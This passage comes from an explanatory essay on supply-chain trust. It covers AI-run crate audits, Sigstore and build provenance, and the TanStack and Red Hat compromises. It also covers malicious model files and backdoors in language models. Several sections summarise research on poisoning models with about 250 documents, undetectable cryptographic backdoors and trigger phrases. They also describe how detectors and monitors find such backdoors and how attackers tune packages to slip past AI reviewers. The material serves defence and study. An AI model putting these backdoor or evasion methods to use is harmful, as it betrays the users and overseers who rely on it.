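Requiring a working demonstration of each flaw is a good way to keep false alarms away from maintainers. A Rust audit posted by Openwall (2026) discards or downgrades findings without one, and describes findings based only on reading the code as the main source of noise in AI security work. Agents often don't provide a demonstration. Without instructions to provide evidence, Claude stored a report from an automatic error detector for only three of its 99 findings on git2.

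### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Momeu and Sen then audited 19 widely used crates and confirmed 269 flaws, at a median cost of $42 per audit. By November 2026, they had reported 78 of these flaws. Maintainers had fixed 24 of those and rejected none. Another 25 of the 269 had been fixed independently, and the researchers had yet to report 118.

Some of the remaining reports may have been too recent for maintainers to deal with. But people are now a bottleneck in both reporting and fixing flaws, because researchers must check findings before sending them and maintainers must write and test fixes. The Rust Foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence* describes similar work on more than 200 important crates, where many AI reports were valid and the foundation was helping the owners fix the flaws. Until a fix arrives, a user who knows about a flaw has to decide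 whether to keep using the crate, and an AI review does not make that decision easier.

### Does cheap review make trust in authors unnecessary?

Low cost is a strong argument for relying on AI review. At $3 per crate, auditing all 45 crates that imports don't cover would cost Elm's developers about $135. They could run the audits themselves and repeat them for every new version, without having to trust another organisation's reviewers. An AI reviewer may miss some flaws, but it is likely to find more than a developer who never reads the code.

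However, an AI review gives much better grounds for rejecting a crate than for accepting it. If an agent reports a flaw and provides a program that triggers it, anyone can run the program instead of trusting the agent. There is no such test for a report that a crate is safe. Three of the DeepSeek audits found at most two new flaws each and stopped within 19 minutes, after spending no more than $0.40 of a $10 budget. A user who saw only an approval could not tell such an audit from a thorough one.

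Users of a shared AI approval therefore have to trust that its publisher ran the model, gave it suitable instructions and didn't hide an unfavourable result. Elm's developers can avoid relying on the publisher by running the model themselves, but they still depend on the company that trained it.

*Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make such dependence explicit. The tool gives each assumption a penalty and looks for the set with the lowest total penalty that implies a crate is safe. In the paper's example, a user wants to install a crate written by Alice, which depends on another written by Bob. The user could assume that the crate has many downloads (30) and that a crate with many downloads is safe (20), for a total of 50. Or they could trust Alice (20) and Bob (5), and assume that each crate is safe if its author is trustworthy (10 each), for a total of 45.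 The tool chooses the second argument because its total is lower.

Suppose the user hears that someone has stolen Bob's account and raises the cost of trusting him from 5 to 30. The argument based on the authors now costs 70, so the tool uses the argument based on downloads instead. An audit works the same way, as an assumption that a crate is safe if a particular auditor approved it. An AI auditor adds another possible argument, but the user still has to set the cost of believing it.

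### Ten reviews by one model

Collecting several reviews can help make up for an unreliable reviewer only if the reviews don't all miss the same backdoors. Suppose a model misses one backdoor in ten. If three of its reviews were independent, all three would miss the same backdoor only once in 1,000 cases. But if the model always misses the same kind of backdoor, three or even ten reviews will miss that kind as often as one does.

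Real audits fall between these extremes. Of the 51 flaws in git2 that were not already public, 15 turned up in only one of the 24 audits, so repeating an audit helps. Using a different model also helps. With full instructions, three Claude audits found 26 of these flaws and three DeepSeek audits found 25, with 18 in common.

That overlap also allows a rough test of whether the two models found flaws independently, with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If they did, and all flaws were equally easy to find, the total would be about 26 × 25 / 18, or 36. The whole study found at least 51. Some of the difference may come from flaws outside the scope of these six audits, but the two models may also have tended to miss the same flaws.

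In all 24 audits, the agents read git2's public issue list, so they also shared a source of information. The checks on their work were closely related too, since the judge came from the same company as Claude Opus 5.5 and the second scorer was Claude Opus 5.5 itself. No person graded the findings, although people checked the ones that Momeu and Sen reported to maintainers.

The problem is worse with a deliberate attacker, who can run the same model on a malicious package before publishing it and keep changing the code until the model no longer flags it. If most users rely on that model, the attacker has in effect tested the package against their reviews in advance. Reviews by other models and by people would make this harder, but users can look for varied reviews only if reviewers disclose which model they used.

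## What do signatures and build records prove?

Few people can find an independent review of every package they install, but they can more often find evidence of where a package came from. Developers used to provide this evidence by signing packages with a PGP key, which they had to protect for years. Package registries have largely replaced these keys with signatures tied to developers' existing accounts, and with records from the systems that build the packages.

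### Signing without keeping a key

Sigstore is a free signing service backed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. It lets developers sign each release with a new key that they never have to store. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process, which would go like this if Ana signed a release of her package:

1. Ana's signing program creates a new pair of keys and has her log in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub. The login provider issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the account.
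2. The program sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the key to Ana's account, and publishes the certificate in a log. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
3. The program signs the release with the private key and then discards the key.
4. The program sends the release's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which records the time. Anyone can read the logs, and an operator who changed an old entry would leave evidence that others could detect.
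5. When Ben downloads the release, his program checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the account Ben expects, and that the log contains the signature.

The recorded time matters because the certificate expires quickly. Suppose Ana's certificate was valid from 14:00 to 14:10, and Ben checks her release two years later. The log shows that she signed at 14:02, so Ben can still accept the signature. If someone had copied her private key and used it the next day, the log would show a time outside those ten minutes, and Ben's program would reject the signature. Developers therefore don't have to announce that an old key is no longer safe, which PGP users had to do.

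If a thief takes over a developer's account and signs malware, the signature stays valid even after the developer recovers the account. Users need some other way to learn that they should reject the file, such as a list of blocked releases.

Ben also has to know which account should have signed Ana's package. An attacker can publish a fake version under a similar name and get a valid signature for it with their own account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* accordingly describes the service's guarantees as "relatively minimal".

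### Publishing from a registered workflow

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of login to upload packages. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and automated workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub or another build service gives it an identifying token, which the registry accepts instead of a password or stored credential. npm, PyPI and Crates.io support this.

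A project that publishes this way no longer needs a long-lived credential that an attacker could steal, and on npm and Crates.io it can refuse uploads made with one. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. Refusing such uploads would have blocked the 20 releases for which the attacker had only a stolen publishing token, but not the 21 that came from a stolen account, because an attacker who controls the account can also change its settings.

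The workflow can also use Sigstore to sign an attestation that records which repository, workflow and source code version produced a file. npm introduced these records, which it calls provenance, in April 2023. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) argues that a maintainer's own key can show who signed a package but does not verifiably link the package to its source code.

PyPI added attestations in November 2024. The registry verifies each one at upload and rejects any that fail, to avoid repeating its experience with PGP (PyPI, 2024). Projects that use trusted publishing and PyPI's standard GitHub workflow step produce attestations by default, according to Sigstore, so their maintainers may not notice that they are signing anything.

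The SLSA standard (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far people can rely on a build record. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service makes and signs the record, so an impostor cannot produce one that names someone else's repository. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot affect another and the code being built cannot reach the signing credentials. npm's built-in provenance meets level 2. In a review of the TanStack attack, SLSA (2026) explains that users at level 2 have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at level 3 they trust the build platform. GitHub projects can reach level 3 by using a shared workflow written by someone else, but users then have to trust whoever controls it.

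### How Sigstore compares with a web of trust

| | PGP web of trust | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| Whom users rely on | Introducers they have chosen | The login provider, Sigstore, and people who monitor its logs |
| What happens if one of them fails | A careless introducer can mislead the users who trust that person | A hacked login provider can let an attacker sign as any of its users |
| Effort for developers | Protecting a key for years and collecting signatures from other people | Logging in, or setting up a workflow once |
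| What becomes public | Who certified whom, and roughly when | The signer's email address or workflow, and when each signing took place |

Sigstore is much easier for developers to use than PGP, but it brings back the central authority that PGP's supporters wanted to avoid. PyPI compares this to the way web browsers rely on certificate authorities. An attacker who controlled Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, could obtain a certificate in anyone's name. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, five people from different companies and academic institutions hold a set of master keys with authority over Fulcio. Someone who gained control of those keys could impersonate the entire service, and its administrators could not recover without regaining control.

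Sigstore's main protection against this is its public log. Programs that verify signatures must reject any certificate missing from the log, so an attacker who obtains a certificate in Ana's name leaves an entry that she could find. But she has to monitor the log herself, because Fulcio doesn't do it for her. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a ready-made workflow that anyone with a GitHub repository can use to watch the log for their own identity. A hosted service that would send alerts to anyone who filled in a form was still only a suggestion in December 2025. A web of trust has no comparable protection, since a thief with someone's PGP key can sign a file and show it to a single victim.

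The log also reduces privacy somewhat. A developer who logs in personally to sign exposes their email address, even if they have hidden it on GitHub. In an example from Sigstore's article on privacy, a search for one address returned 112 entries. Such searches became easier in October 2025, when Blauzvern and Martin-Jones released a searchable copy of the log (*Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*, 2025). Unlike PGP signatures, these entries don't show who has met whom. A project that signs through a workflow exposes its repository's name, which is usually already public.

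### How many packages have signatures?

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often developers signed their work before most of these changes took effect. Its figures are for 2023 and include Docker Hub, which hosts container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run), and Hugging Face.

| Registry | What developers sign | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
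|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Individual changes to a model's files | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, which probably explains why its signing rate is so high. But more than a quarter of its signatures failed the researchers' checks, mostly because of expired, missing or faulty keys. Some of the expired keys were still valid when the developer signed, but PGP has no public log to prove it. Docker Hub had a perfect score, but its signing tool does not let anyone upload an invalid signature, and the researchers could only check whether a signature was present.

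Registries' decisions seemed to affect signing more than fear of attacks did. Signing on PyPI declined after the site stopped encouraging it in 2018. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks, had no discernible effect on signing at any of the registries. On every registry except Maven Central, a file was about 40 times more likely to be signed if an earlier file from the same package was. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the hardest part of signing is starting. The difference may also exist because some developers care about signing and others don't.

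Attestations have since spread much further than voluntary PGP signatures did. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads that year included an attestation. More than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. These were under a tenth of all projects on PyPI but accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded, so the projects that adopted it tend to be active.

On npm, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The samples included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, so the share among all npm packages is probably lower. Adoption was far lower in some other registries, with Sigstore signatures on 5.9% of the sampled RubyGems releases and 0.1% of those on Maven Central.

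### How often do users check them?

An attestation protects users only if someone checks it, and nobody appears to have measured how many installations include a check. The tools suggest that the share is low. npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`. Ledger, a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, warns its developers that this command runs after installation, so any install scripts have already run. In sample output from the command for a project with 1,267 packages, all have a signature from npm itself, which shows that the registry served the file, but only 74 have verified attestations.

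Python users also have to do extra work. ONNX, a project for moving AI models between programs, tells users to install a separate tool and give it the name of the file they want to check. Someone with 100 dependencies is unlikely to do this by hand for each one.

The best evidence of automatic checking comes from pnpm's optional rule that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that 4,516 public GitHub repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, had turned it on. But 37.1% of these repositories made exceptions for certain releases, most often for a manually published version of semver.

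The rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks. It could not flag the others, because no earlier release of those packages had stronger evidence. Even 17 is optimistic, because the attackers had no reason to evade a rule that hardly anyone used. The rule tests only whether evidence exists, so an attacker could add a valid build record from their own repository. Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule with the access they already had. Refusing to install any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 without checking any signatures.

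A stricter program could record which workflow signed earlier releases and raise an alarm if a different one signs the next. PyPI describes a version of this in which users trust the first identity they see for a package, much as many PGP users trusted the first key. Certificates often include the version of the code that the workflow was building, so a program that compares the full identity may report a new signer with every release. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, this caused at least one alarm for 125 of 165 packages. Ignoring the version reduced the number to 23.

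However, comparing signers would have caught none of the 41 malicious releases, because none had a Sigstore signature. A program would also have to reject unsigned releases, which would bring back the problem with semver. The program would still depend on the first identity being right. A web of trust could help with that if people Ana trusts vouched that a package's releases should come from a particular repository.

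### When attackers take over the build

The malicious TanStack releases of May 2026 had genuine build records because the attackers had hijacked the project's own release process. SLSA explains how the attackers got from an ordinary pull request to TanStack's publishing rights:

1. They opened a pull request from their own copy of the code. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran the code in it with the main project's privileges.
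2. The code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that TanStack's workflows shared to save time.
3. The release workflow later loaded those files. The attackers' code then searched the workflow's memory, found the token that identified it to npm and Sigstore, and used the token to publish.

The attackers did not need a maintainer's password, and they did not change the release workflow. Rapid7, a security company, reports that they uploaded two malicious versions of each of 42 packages between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also hit that day. Investigators it hired found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

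The build system did not meet SLSA level 3, although some reports described the malicious packages' records as level 3. That level forbids builds from sharing a cache in this way and from accessing the signing credentials, so a system that met it would have blocked this attack. Both workflow runs that published malware also ended in failure, and SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published during failed runs could have shortened the attack by hours.

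Three weeks later, attackers exploited a different weakness at Red Hat, a large Linux company. According to Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, the attackers took over an employee's GitHub account and added malicious code to several repositories without review. They then started Red Hat's own workflows, which published at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance.

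A level 3 build system would probably not have prevented this, because it would have built the malicious code it was given. A newer part of the SLSA standard covers source code, including, for example, records of whether a change met a project's review requirements. Users who insisted on such a record could have rejected the Red Hat packages, provided the attackers could not approve their own changes.

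Independent rebuilding would also have worked better against the TanStack attack than the Red Hat one. If someone had rebuilt TanStack's packages from the same source code on another system, the new copies would not have contained the malware from the cache, and comparing them with the published packages would have exposed the difference. Rebuilding the Red Hat packages would have reproduced the malware because the source code itself was malicious.

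Hijacked builds are still less common than stolen credentials. Santos-Grueiro found that attackers had published 119 of the 4,229 malicious npm versions in the census through a project's own trusted publisher. Hijacked builds may become more common as more projects stop using passwords and tokens to publish.

Build records can still help people understand such an attack afterwards. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* describes how investigators used them after a 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Two of the malicious versions came through the project's own workflow, and attackers uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked, so removing the malicious code from the workflow would not have been enough to stop the attack.

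### Signing a model

A downloadable model usually consists of several files, with the weights often split among many of them. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, the signer lists all the files with their hashes and signs the list. To check a model, the user's software verifies the signature and then recomputes every hash, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the accompanying software. If an attacker replaces one file of weights, its hash no longer matches the list, and if the attacker also changes the list, the signature no longer verifies.

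The signature is a separate file, so developers don't have to repackage the model. They can sign with Sigstore, a company's own certificates or an ordinary pair of keys. With an ordinary pair, users have to find out whose key it is, the problem PGP's introducers were meant to solve. With Sigstore, users state which identity and login provider they expect, as shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. It announced the first full version of the model-signing software, which Sigstore's developers built with OpenSSF, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer.

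Signatures prove less about modified models. Suppose a company signs a model, and Ben fine-tunes it and uploads the result. The company's signature doesn't match Ben's weights, so he signs the new files himself. A user can then verify that the files came from Ben, but not that he started from the company's model. Most models on the hubs are modified versions of others, so a user would often need a signed record of each step as well as a signature on the final files.

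It is unclear how many developers sign their models in late 2026. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that only about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023 had signatures, and the site marked 296 of those as verified. The site showed users whether a signature had passed its check but did not publish the signer's key, so nobody outside the company could repeat it. A signature on one change didn't cover the rest of the model, which might include unsigned changes by other people.

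Those signatures used an older method, and no comparable count seems to exist for the new one. Experience with package registries suggests that few people will sign models unless the hubs require it or sign by default. In 2024, Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing.

### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a program. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model, and can also record its developer, version, licence, training data, base model and known limits. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats, have fields for this information. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with accurate bills of materials can quickly work out which of its models might be affected.

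The bill of materials can list only what its author knows about, and Adhikesaven and colleagues found that developers don't always know every model that theirs depends on. A developer can also leave out an embarrassing dataset, and users can't check the list against the finished weights.

Signing the bill of materials shows who made its statements and prevents others from changing them unnoticed, but it doesn't make them true. Likewise, signing a model's weights doesn't show that they are safe. A developer could train a model on poisoned data without knowing it and then sign the backdoored model, and its signature and hashes would pass every check.

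## Can a web of trust vouch for an AI model?

A signature can't show what a model learned in training, so someone would still have to vouch for the model's behaviour. But people can only vouch for what they can check. They can check a model file for code that attacks the computer loading it, as they would check any program for malware, but checking the weights for a backdoor is far harder.

### Model files that run code

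Developers have stored many models in pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add one that downloads malware when someone loads the model, before they have asked it anything.

Newer formats such as SafeTensors hold only the weights, so loading them runs no code from the file. However, the folder containing the weights may also contain programs. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, with a description copied almost word for word from the real one. It came with a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The fake reached Hugging Face's list of top trending projects in May 2026. It had 244,000 downloads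 and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, but HiddenLayer thought someone had almost certainly inflated both numbers. Like GitHub stars, these counts are weak evidence that anyone has examined the files.

Users can also turn off protections themselves. In Transformers, a popular library for running models, the setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets a model's folder supply Python code that runs during loading. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* tracked 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found that code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%. Some of that code turned this setting on for a flagged model, and none of the recurring patterns in the code checked where the model came from. But a flag doesn't always mean an attack. The flagged model that appeared most often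 was one of Hugging Face's own test models.

### What scanners find

Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Attackers can get past these scanners by using a function that is not on the list or by compressing the file in a way the scanner can't open. They can also test their files on public scanners before uploading them.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. For example, if a model opens a connection to an outside computer and then attaches a command shell to that connection, someone is probably trying to take control of the machine.

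They ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and confirmed that 41 were malicious, all on Hugging Face. They then tried four existing scanners on the same 41 models. The table also shows how often each scanner raised a false alarm on a separate set of 252 harmless models.

| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models it caught | False alarms on 252 harmless models |
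|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 16 |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 56% | 16 |
| Fickling | 80% | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 91 |

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the harmless models. Its detection rate is harder to judge because it had found the 41 malicious models itself. In a fairer test on 10,000 of the models, the four scanners together flagged 565. Only eight of these were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. A model can crash before its malicious code runs, so it makes sense to use both kinds of scanner.

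One of the 41 gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. Its description implied about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it.

Such models are rare. Ali and Case found about one for every 2,600 Hugging Face models they scanned. An earlier survey they cite found 91 among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The two studies used different methods, so the difference doesn't show that attacks have become more common.

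### Model names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that if an author deleted their account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. In the paper's invented example, DentalAI publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deleted its account and an attacker registered the name, any clinic software that fetched the model by name would download the attacker's version.

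Users might notice if the model had been missing for a while, because their software would have stopped working. They would get no such warning if DentalAI had first moved the model to another account, because Hugging Face would redirect requests to the new address. Once an attacker registered the old name, the redirect would end and the same requests would fetch the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both offered models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered the abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to them, and got into the environments where the services ran the models. Google had marked such models as verified, but this meant only that they would run on Vertex AI. After the researchers reported the problem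 in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose authors' accounts had disappeared.

Name reuse defeats any reputation attached to an account, just as account theft does. A vouch for a model should therefore include the hash of the exact files, as a cargo-crev review does, so that it doesn't cover an attacker's version.

### Poisoned training data

Safe file formats and fixed hashes don't protect against a backdoor in the weights. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data with examples that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Language models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

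*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, and the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

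This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. More complicated behaviour might require more documents, and the experiments did not include models as large as today's best. But they show that an attacker may not need many more poisoned documents for a bigger model.

They also show how hard it would be to vouch for training data. The largest models learned from 260 billion tokens, which are words and parts of words. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average. If the clean documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them, and an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Software could search all the documents and would probably notice gibberish, but other kinds of poison can look like ordinary text.

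Vouching for the developer would not solve this either. A completely honest developer can collect the 250 documents by accident.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A malicious developer has more options than someone who can only add documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, without the bank finding out.

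"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a company training a loan-approval model for a bank can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in it. The company adds a hidden signature check to the model. Normally the check fails and the model behaves as it should. To get a loan approved, the company uses its private key to make small changes to the application that encode a valid signature. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find a single application on which the backdoored model and the original would disagree.

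This hides the backdoor from someone who can only test the model. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The developer follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers the procedure starts from. Telling the result apart from a model without a backdoor would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

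Neither of those models has more than one hidden layer, whereas modern language models have dozens. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*. The developer builds the first layer around a secret pattern *z* that can be added to any input *x* with almost no effect on the output of the model *M*:

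*M*(*x* + *z*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

The developer can use this to make two different inputs look nearly the same to the model, for instance to hide something from a security system. Even unlimited computing power would rarely reveal the tampering, because honestly trained networks of this kind contain such patterns too. But a malicious developer knows one of these patterns, while nobody else can feasibly find any. The developer's advantage grows roughly as 2 to the power of *n*/*m*, so it is very large if the first layer compresses its input a lot.

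Nobody has shown that these methods work on an ordinary large language model. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it is far too slow to use, and even the honest versions of those models would have to contain scrambled code. Still, unless its cryptographic assumptions are wrong, the theory rules out a general test that would clear every kind of model.

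Attackers who can only poison data are in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attackers who influence training only through how they label examples. Suppose an attacker uses 5,000 examples, labelled as triggers or non-triggers, to teach a model which inputs should set off the backdoor. A defender with 5,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers about as well. A trigger rule too hard for the defender's model to learn would also have been too hard for the attacker's. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, attack and defence succeeded or failed together.

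However, the defender needs many correctly labelled triggers, and will normally have them only after the backdoor has done some harm. Kaneko's result is about working out the rule behind a backdoor, not noticing that there is one.

### How well detection works in 2026

A backdoor detector can be useful in practice without catching every conceivable backdoor. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for models whose weights are public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

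This is a good result for a tool that does not need to know the trigger in advance. But 13 clean models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13. On a hub with two million models, even a 1% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The scanner also works mainly on fixed triggers, so it may miss a backdoor that depends on context.

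Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, made the task more realistic by giving the defender neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models and tried several ways to recover the triggers. Three methods that automatically search for effective prompts never found a trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor.

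A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, which a real auditor couldn't do. Trying every pair of tokens from a list of that size would mean testing 576 million phrases. Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. One in the study made the model speak badly of a particular celebrity whenever he came up.

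A detector can also find hints of a backdoor without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them activated the backdoor. These phrases would give an auditor good reason to investigate but would not prove anything to the model's developer.

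Monitoring a model while it runs may be more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple monitor of a model's internal activity predicted almost perfectly when the model would misbehave. The test models had known backdoors, so the monitor may do worse on others. Even if monitoring works, it protects people already using a model but does not let an evaluator certify the model beforehand.

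### What a voucher can attest to

A careful voucher can therefore make several useful statements about a model, but none of them amounts to having read it.

| Statement | Who could make it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These files came from this developer | The developer, by signing them | The developer may be dishonest, or may not know about a backdoor |
| The developer trained the model on this data | The developer, or an auditor with access to the training systems | The data may include a few hundred poisoned documents |
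| This model is a modified version of that one | The developer, or someone who has compared the weights | The original may have a backdoor |
| These files got this result on this test | An evaluator | The test may not include the trigger |

Users who doubt a code review can read the code themselves, but with a model they depend more on the people who made and tested it. Yet trusting those people gives them less assurance than it would for code, because even the developer may not know what the model has learned.

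### Fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies

A problem in one model can spread to models built on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* describes distilbert-student, a text classifier that a scanner had flagged because of its pickle file. People had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which used SafeTensors. The rest kept the older format. The researchers found 419 fine-tuned versions of all the flagged models, and 43 of these were also flagged. More may have problems, since nobody had scanned most of the classifier's 24 descendants.

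Converting a file to SafeTensors removes any code in it but not a backdoor in the weights. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text, the backdoors weakened only slowly.

Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work from the same year on models that behave normally until someone fine-tunes them. An evaluator could test such a base model thoroughly and find nothing, because the harmful behaviour appears only after fine-tuning. A vouch for a base model should therefore not extend automatically to models built on it.

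Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. A merged model can inherit problems from any of its parents, so its record has to name every parent. Averaging might weaken a backdoor that only one parent has, but an evaluator would have to test the merged model to find out.

Compressed copies need their own tests too. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its parts. Removing half of the components called attention heads cut the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But a backdoor that made models respond negatively still worked 61% to 81% of the time after the researchers removed 90% of the models' parts. That was more often than before pruning, although the models could then only guess on the knowledge test. Quantization,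 the more common way to compress a model, rounds the weights instead of removing them, so it may affect backdoors differently.

### Recording and proving lineage

Hugging Face lets uploaders name their base model, and most studies of model lineage rely on these labels. An uploader can leave the label out or get it wrong. Someone who has both models can check a claimed link by comparing their weights, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. This works less well after a merge or heavy further training. It also can't detect a model that only supplied training examples, as Qwen3 32B did for Olmo 3, since none of its weights are in the new model.

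A developer could also use the secret pattern that Bogdanov and colleagues described, *z*, to prove that they trained a model. The developer reveals *z*, and anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output for *z* as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could feasibly have found such a pattern. Because the pattern depends on the fixed first layer, it should still work after changes to later layers, which would help to identify fine-tuned copies. Revealing *z* gives away the backdoor, but the developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they know *z*. This method works only for the restricted type of network covered by Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, and any developer who can use it to prove authorship also holds a working backdoor.

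Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having developers prove that they trained a model correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor by choosing them. The user could supply the numbers, or several independent parties could generate them together. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training, which is already the most expensive part of making a large model. The proof also would not reveal poisoned documents in the training data, because the developer could truthfully prove that the model was trained correctly on data that included them.

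Evaluation results are easier to verify. An evaluator can sign a statement that gives the model's hash, the exact version of the test and the score. If the weights and the test are both public, anyone with enough computing power can rerun the test. But developers can train a model to do well on a public test, so evaluators have good reason to keep some questions secret, and users then have to trust the reported score. In principle, an evaluator could add a cryptographic proof that the model produced the answers that were scored, though this wouldn't show that the test was any good.

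### Three evaluators, two paths

Suppose a company wants to buy a model from a publisher, P. The company trusts two auditors, A1 and A2, who check other organisations' work. A1 vouches for an evaluator, E1. A2 vouches for P, and P vouches for two more evaluators, E2 and E3. All three evaluators test the model and pass it.

The buyer has three endorsements, which reach it by these routes:

- buyer → A1 → E1 → model
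- buyer → A2 → P → E2 → model
- buyer → A2 → P → E3 → model

The paths through E2 and E3 both depend on A2 and P, so only two of the three paths are independent. A maximum-flow calculation in which each party can pass on one unit of trust also gives two. If P is dishonest, or someone steals its account, the buyer can rely only on the path through E1. Even if P recommended ten more evaluators, the buyer would still have only two independent paths.

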